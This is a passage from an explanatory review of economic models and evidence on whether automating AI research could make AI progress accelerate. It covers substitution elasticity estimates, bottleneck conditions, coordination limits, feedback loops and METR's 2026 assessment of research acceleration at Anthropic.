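### Estimates from four AI companies

Before 2025 the debate relied on a σ from elsewhere, usually an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu produced the first estimate for AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method follows from the definition of σ. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so the change in companies' compute per employee shows how readily they swap one for the other:

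ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the rental price of a unit of computation. Each company has its own constant, which removes lasting differences between companies.

This equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But if an idea has to work in the largest models, researchers must test it in experiments that grow as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This adds a term to the equation:

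ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln(training compute)

The two equations produce opposite results. With compute as the input, σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements, at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

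The reason is that the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If buyers do this as an input gets cheaper, they must be using it in place of something else, but if they do it as the input gets more expensive, they must have no good replacement for it.

The next table gives the main results and the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

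| Sample or method | σ, compute as input | σ, near-frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind alone | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

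Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as giving qualitatively similar results, which is true of the right-hand column. But in the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently moves the estimate of σ below one, where compute becomes a bottleneck, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above one. Allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data also roughly doubles the standard errors of the main estimates, to 0.66 and 0.42.

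### Problems with the company data

The figures for research compute are the weakest. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Other evidence suggests a very different ratio. Besides the 90% estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Some of the gap may come from what each source counts as training. A different ratio would not change the estimates of σ if it were constant, but nobody knows how the ratio has changed over time.

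A fixed ratio does most damage to the estimate near zero. It means that, in the data, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Putting the ratio into the second equation makes research compute cancel out, leaving

ln H = constant − σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(training compute)

The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, after accounting for training compute, headcount did not fall as wages rose relative to compute prices. The estimate uses no data on how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

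Other figures also involve guesswork. The headcounts include sales and office staff. The wage data are good for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, but for the rest Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They had to guess which chips each company used.

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to separate cause from effect. Companies expanded their training runs enormously in these years, and something that made researchers more productive could have raised both their wages and the compute they used. Using local wages for skilled workers is meant to address this, since those wages affect what a company must pay but presumably not how it does research.

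It is also hard to choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Reasons to think compute limits are weak

Davidson argues in the Forethought paper that σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates for manufacturing come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become faster and more capable. Better researchers would choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before a run begins and stop unpromising runs early. Some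 improvements, such as better tools built around a model, need few large experiments.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit whatever they have in abundance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson also accepted that a low σ is less plausible because the ratio of labour to compute in AI has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This evidence is weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments.

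Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and so does E, whatever the value of σ. This removes the bottleneck, and the condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1. But the number of relevant experiments stays the same if companies use the better algorithms to build more capable models and ideas need testing in models of that size, as Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes.

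Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. The second point is weaker than it looks because it concerns the whole world's compute. The leading companies may make much of the progress, and their compute could have grown as fast as their training runs.

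Some direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimates how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight NVIDIA H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

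But the computation used to develop the other three quarters grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations. The figures also cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. A company has to pay for those too, since it cannot know in advance which ideas will work.

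### Reasons to think compute limits are strong

People who train large models report that small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, so researchers with only small models could have tried it and given up.

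*Why does hardware grow like algorithms?*, an essay on the Overcoming Bias blog, bases a broader argument on the coincidence that algorithms have improved at rates within a factor of two of hardware's, although large companies make chips and small, scattered groups write algorithms. On one production-planning problem, solutions became 43 million times faster over 15 years, about 1,000-fold from processors and 43,000-fold from algorithms. Over 25 years, methods for solving large systems of equations gained four orders of magnitude from hardware and six from software.

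The essay suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and that hardware limits how many people can explore. Better hardware might also make it worthwhile to use known algorithms that work well only at scale. In either case, researchers would get much less credit for past gains, and automating their work would achieve much less on fixed hardware.

If this explanation is right, algorithms that cannot run in parallel should improve more slowly as single processors stop getting much faster, while parallel ones should keep improving at the same pace. The fields covered earlier give mixed support. Gurobi reported little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004, and the field revived with methods designed for GPUs. However, SAT solvers running on single processors kept improving.

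Ege Erdil's *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* finds a similarly even split in computer vision and chess but explains it without appealing to a bottleneck. In computer vision, better algorithms account for about 40% of the improvement between 2012 and 2022, and more compute and data account for the other 60%. In chess, Stockfish 8 on a 1997 computer would have rated about 500 Elo points above the programs of that time, and running it on a 2015 computer would have added another 400.

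Erdil assumes that performance is the product of several factors and that people divide a growing budget among them to make the fastest progress. In steady growth, spending on each factor then rises at the same rate as the budget, so each factor grows at that rate multiplied by its r. Factors that contribute equally must therefore have similar values of r. If compute accumulates as people buy it, its r is one, so the r of software should also be about one.

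The coincidence therefore cannot by itself show that hardware drives software. Some of the examples are also unrepresentative, because the physics simulations behind the pattern were chosen for showing gains from software. Erdil's explanation also gives little support to an explosion on fixed hardware, because the budget in the model pays for both researchers and experiments. An r of one describes what happens when both grow, and r would be lower if experiments could not grow.

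Informed guesses about the outcome differ less than the arguments do. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought abundant AI labour with limited compute might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson considers a ceiling on the speed-up below 10 times implausible and puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude within a year on existing hardware. Anson Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives it about 15% in the Epoch AI survey.

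Guesses about the effect of cutting compute also suggest how much it matters, although a shrinking stock of chips differs from a fixed one. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would roughly halve the speed of human researchers' progress. If AI did all the research, the same cut would slow progress by a factor of about 3.5, because the company could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

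### Experiments on AI researchers

The clearest test would be a randomised trial like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but varying staff as well as compute. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed this as something AI companies could do, and noted that it would be expensive. Running the trial with AI systems in place of human researchers would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

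Some tests of AI systems now vary or fix the resources available for research. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave AI agents real machine-learning research problems and found only a weak positive relationship between the resources they used and their best results. Gains came mostly early in a run and levelled off after about nine hours. The agents were losing track of their own work and used the extra resources for retries, debugging and near-repeats of old experiments, so this result does not show that compute has low returns.

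*TasteVal* (2026) fixes compute and tests how well AI systems and human experts use it. The researcher, human or AI, gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip, to use within 120 hours, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. If better choices of experiment produce much better results from the same 40 hours, ability can substitute for compute, at least at this scale.

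*RSIGym* (2026) instead lets an experimenter change an AI researcher's total budget while keeping everything else the same. The agent spends that budget on generating data, training models and evaluating them, and can see what remains. An experiment that varied both the researcher's ability and the budget would give an estimate of how far one can replace the other. That estimate would still be for small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two results differ on whether small experiments are enough.

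## Why returns above one may not be enough for acceleration

In the simplest model, AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of computers whenever r is above one. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that any number of AI researchers can usefully work at the same time, and that each improvement takes effect at once. In 2026, several economists and the philosopher Toby Ord worked out what happens without these assumptions. Most of their changes make acceleration harder, but some make it easier by letting AI improve computer chips, earn the money to buy more of them, and become better at research as well as cheaper to run.

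### Research tasks that people still do

Research consists of many tasks, and AI cannot yet do all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose a project requires ten equally demanding tasks, and AI becomes able to do nine of them instantly. The researchers can all move to the tenth task, so the project goes ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI then make no difference until it can do the tenth task too.

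Charles Jones, who devised the Jones equation, and Christopher Tonetti have applied the same idea to the whole economy. They find that automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks left to people are "weak links" that limit output even when machines do most of the work.

Tadepalli turns this into a test for AI research. The model holds human staff and computing power fixed and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computation yields on tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks only humans can do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. Acceleration therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

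To find the condition for efficiency, suppose that AI does nearly all the tasks. Research input then doubles whenever efficiency doubles, as in the simplest model, so the familiar growth-rate ratio must exceed one. Here it applies to the cost of running a model:

r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

To find the condition for capability, suppose instead that AI labour is unlimited, so that only the human-only tasks hold research back. Let h be their share of all tasks and L the number of human researchers. If every task is needed in a fixed proportion, as in the ten-task project, the most research possible is L/h. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the ceiling is higher:

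greatest possible research = L · h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, with zero meaning fixed proportions. Halving h doubles the ceiling if σ is zero and quadruples it if σ is 0.5. For growth to accelerate, the ceiling must more than double for each doubling of research input, which gives the second ratio:

r_C = rate at which h shrinks / ((1 − σ) · growth rate of research input)

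Both ratios must exceed one, and the smaller of the two determines how sharply growth eventually accelerates.

### Estimates of efficiency and capability returns

Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth described earlier and gets 0.92 log points a year, or a doubling every nine months. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07.

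Capability is harder to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers the rate from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute.

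The next step is to work out how much research a longer time horizon automates. Tadepalli fits a curve to the times people took on METR's test tasks, weighting long tasks more heavily because they take up more working hours. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so the human-only share shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the time horizon grows. With σ at 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, the calculation is

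r_C = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated both calculations 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
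| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions for acceleration hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change the share a good deal. If research input includes experimental compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, research input grows by 1.15 a year and the central efficiency returns fall to 0.80. If efficiency growth is estimated only from the prices of running models, the central returns rise to 1.36. The 49% also depends on the model being right, although the model leaves out experimental compute and never reaches full automation.

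Efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent acceleration, since its return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation accelerates, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The most useful new data would therefore show how quickly the cost of running leading models falls at a fixed level of performance, and how that rate responds to research effort.

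The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The curve for task lengths depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour instead reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. If research also needs every task in fixed proportions, the returns fall to about 0.5.

The method also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but choosing a promising research direction has neither. If the work left to people is hard for AI for reasons other than its length, longer time horizons will let AI automate less of it than the curve implies.

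### Limits to working in parallel

Ho and Whitfill criticised the Jones equation for setting no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and Tadepalli's model has the same feature. Even with λ at 0.5, a hundred million times as many researchers would make progress ten thousand times as fast.

Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

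AI research has similar limits. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also need to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. They could not try every possible model, because even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possibilities.

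Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing up research and putting the results together. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research input is whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them at the same time. In the Jones equation, this becomes

g(A) = θ · A^(−β) · min(E, P)^λ

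where P is the largest research input that anyone can use at once. What matters is how fast P rises as technology improves. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises E by 1% and P by ψ (psi) per cent. Once P is the scarcer of the two, a 1% rise in A changes the growth rate by λψ − β per cent, instead of λ − β. Acceleration then requires ψ · r > 1. The table shows the effect in the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, where r is 2.

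| ψ | Rise in P when A doubles | Each doubling of A, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | At least 100% | 71% as long | Same acceleration as in the simple model |
| 0.75 | 68% | 84% as long | Slower acceleration |
| 0.5 | 41% | Equally long | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 19% | 19% longer | Slowdown |

An r of 2 is compatible with anything from rapid acceleration to a slowdown. Trammell thinks that research has usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. If so, past growth contains little information about ψ, and historical estimates of r cannot settle which would happen. An r below one would still rule out an explosion in this model.

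AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment logs. P could therefore jump when AI takes over from human researchers. A single jump would postpone the limit, but AI researchers would still reach it eventually if their number kept growing faster than P.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. A fixed period helps separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit. Researchers could also check whether past improvements to NanoGPT built on one another, since independent improvements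 could have been found at the same time.

### Delays between rounds of research

Even perfectly coordinated researchers have to wait for results. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete the feedback loop once. It might be seconds for changes to the software tools around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for replacing today's chip-printing technology.

If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, the technology level cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before then and each adds a finite amount. The rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit into one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit.

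In the earlier example with r at 2, the doublings of A take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If training each new model takes at least three months, every later doubling would be shorter than one round of training. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but only if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last. With equal percentage gains, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential. Ord finds such steady growth quite plausible, with AI capabilities eventually levelling off as they approach some limit.

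A minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but not dangerously fast progress. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even though growth would not be accelerating.

In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements feed back into research after a delay, and this delay becomes the limiting factor as research gets faster. The paper also concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-sustaining feedback.

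Ord treats a measured r above one over a limited range as only modest evidence of a coming explosion, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path of the technology. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by trial and error.

### Links with hardware and the wider economy

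Other feedback loops could make acceleration possible even if r for software is below one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research fields as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

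A simplified case with two fields shows how this works. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that companies spend a constant amount on chips, replacing old ones with better ones. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance per dollar. If research input rises by 1% in both fields, software eventually improves by r_S per cent and chips by r_H per cent. Because the two multiply, the research force grows by r_S + r_H per cent, and progress accelerates if

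r_S + r_H > 1

If both fields had returns of 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but the two together would. The measured returns for chips are much higher, at about 4 for GPU performance per dollar. The greater uncertainties are whether AI can do chip research and how long factories would take to make each new design.

AI can also pay for its own expansion, since more capable systems earn more money to spend on chips and data. Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on recent trends, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's on capability. A minimum generation time would still prevent growth from becoming infinite.

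Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the current strength of the software loop. They multiply r by the amount by which better algorithms raise a model's capability, and by the amount a more capable model adds to research input. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from Ho and colleagues' work to put many benchmarks on one scale.

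Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Assuming r is one, those 4.5 points must at least double research input for the loop to sustain itself, an increase of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and if labour accounts for a third of research input, the gain is about 3% a point.

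The result is still very uncertain. An average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, and the threshold depends on r. If r is 2, the threshold falls to just under 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also suggests estimating the effect from spending. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one point of capability is worth 15–30% more copies of a model. If running AI researchers accounted for half of research spending, one point would add half of that, or 7.5–15%, to research input. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if AI researchers accounted for at least about half of research spending. That share is unpublished, and Cunningham and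 colleagues list it among the figures they most want to see, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024 and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's finding that both conditions hold in about half of the simulations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a slightly better model adds enough to research today, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth is heading if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent rate. The loop could therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later.

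An acceleration could also be brief if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation in training, and AI improves only one. A tenfold improvement cuts the total by 45%, but even an unlimited improvement cannot cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI-assisted research.

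For the same reason, AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy did not, for instance because they depend on data that companies lack.

### Greater ability instead of greater numbers

The simple model treats better AI as a larger workforce, but Chan and colleagues argued that ability may matter more than numbers. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard equation implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

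Greater ability would also help with the limits on parallel work, because making researchers better does not add colleagues to coordinate with. Trammell accepts that each AI system could develop better research judgement much faster than people can. AI researchers might also come to think in more varied ways than a human team. They currently vary much less, which Trammell regards as a severe limitation, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

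The figures from Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this could raise the returns. If one point of capability is worth 15–30% more copies, the 4.5 points gained from doubling algorithmic efficiency are worth between one and two doublings of the number of copies, so η in Tadepalli's notation would be between 1 and 2. With AI doing all the research, progress would then accelerate if r were above a threshold between 0.5 and 1. Davidson and Houlden reached an η of 2 from different evidence.

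However, the 15–30% range combines two older studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. It also assumes that ability and numbers can always be exchanged at a fixed rate, which the example of the students calls into question. Tadepalli's own model makes the same assumption within each task, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman research judgement could drive an explosion.

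## Speed-ups measured inside AI companies

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. AI's growing role allows a more direct test of models of research progress, because a large rise in research input should make progress faster. However, most of the data belong to the companies, which publish only some of it.

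### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

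METR concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

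When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace, could explain the public models alone. That explanation is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

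METR guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot see the analysis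 behind that finding either.

METR's access did allow it to check one of Anthropic's public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

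### Other explanations for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued after METR's report, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but do show one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same gain from training models to reason a year later.

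In the Jones equation, a new training method of this kind would temporarily raise the constant θ, or make ideas easier to find for a while. Progress could then speed up without any increase in research input, so the faster pace could not be used to estimate λ. METR's view of late 2025 partly fits this explanation. Its view that AI is now the main cause depends on the redacted evidence.

Benchmarks could also exaggerate the acceleration. Companies can most easily train models by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Scores may therefore rise faster than models' ability to do open-ended research. METR says the link between its measure and broader abilities is uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

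Growth in staff and compute can explain an acceleration only if it has itself sped up, because the earlier pace already included the effect of steady expansion. METR's statement about compute concerns training, not experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

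software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, and Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share at under half. The conclusion depends on how much Anthropic expanded its research compute. If it added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still indirectly responsible for the whole gain, but a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without the extra chips.

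### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress that is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of the pace of progress, and more frequent releases don't measure it, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

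AI may be helping even if the pace is steady, because the extra research input may only have offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, as in the US economy. If Google DeepMind's effective research input rose a lot without any acceleration, either λ is small or ideas were quickly getting harder to find. Drawing either conclusion would require an estimate of how much AI added to that input.

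### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more figures on research activity than on the pace of progress. The table lists the main figures from *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and what each one measures.

| Company | Result | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 |
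| Anthropic | About 4 times the output | Median estimate by 130 research staff in March 2026 of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway |
| Anthropic | 52-fold speed-up | How much faster Mythos Preview made a program that trains a small model, in April 2026; Claude Opus 4 managed about 3-fold in May 2025 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Total running time of AI agents in the research organisation in mid-August 2026, in 8-hour days |
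| OpenAI | Highest since January 2025 | Experiments per researcher running any, August 2026 |

None of these figures measures research input in the sense of the Jones equation. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. The 52-fold result depends on how inefficient the original program was. But a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast, so the test shows that AI is very good at one narrow part of research.

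Hours of agent time are even harder to interpret, because an agent may spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, or the reverse. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments partly because they had much more compute.

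Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a large gain. He finds that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive under all the standard economic models he tried. In a Cobb-Douglas model with an exponent of one half on coding, for example, output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

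One reason for doubt is that AI changes which work people choose to do. In its survey of AI users, METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value, since people may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so counting them as four years of added research work would overstate the gain.

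An outside estimate by Epoch AI has the same difficulty. Epoch AI asked AI judges how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change made by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository. By the judges' estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 included changes that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

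### From a faster pace to λ

If research input rises suddenly, before the technology level has time to change much, the Jones equation gives

new pace / old pace = (new input / old input)^λ

Doubling the pace takes twice the input if λ is 1, four times if λ is 0.5, and about ten times if λ is 0.3. To estimate λ, we need both the change in pace and the change in input.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to the input. It first separates software from training compute, which also makes models more capable. If training compute grows as before, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress if it used to provide half of that progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to provide two thirds.

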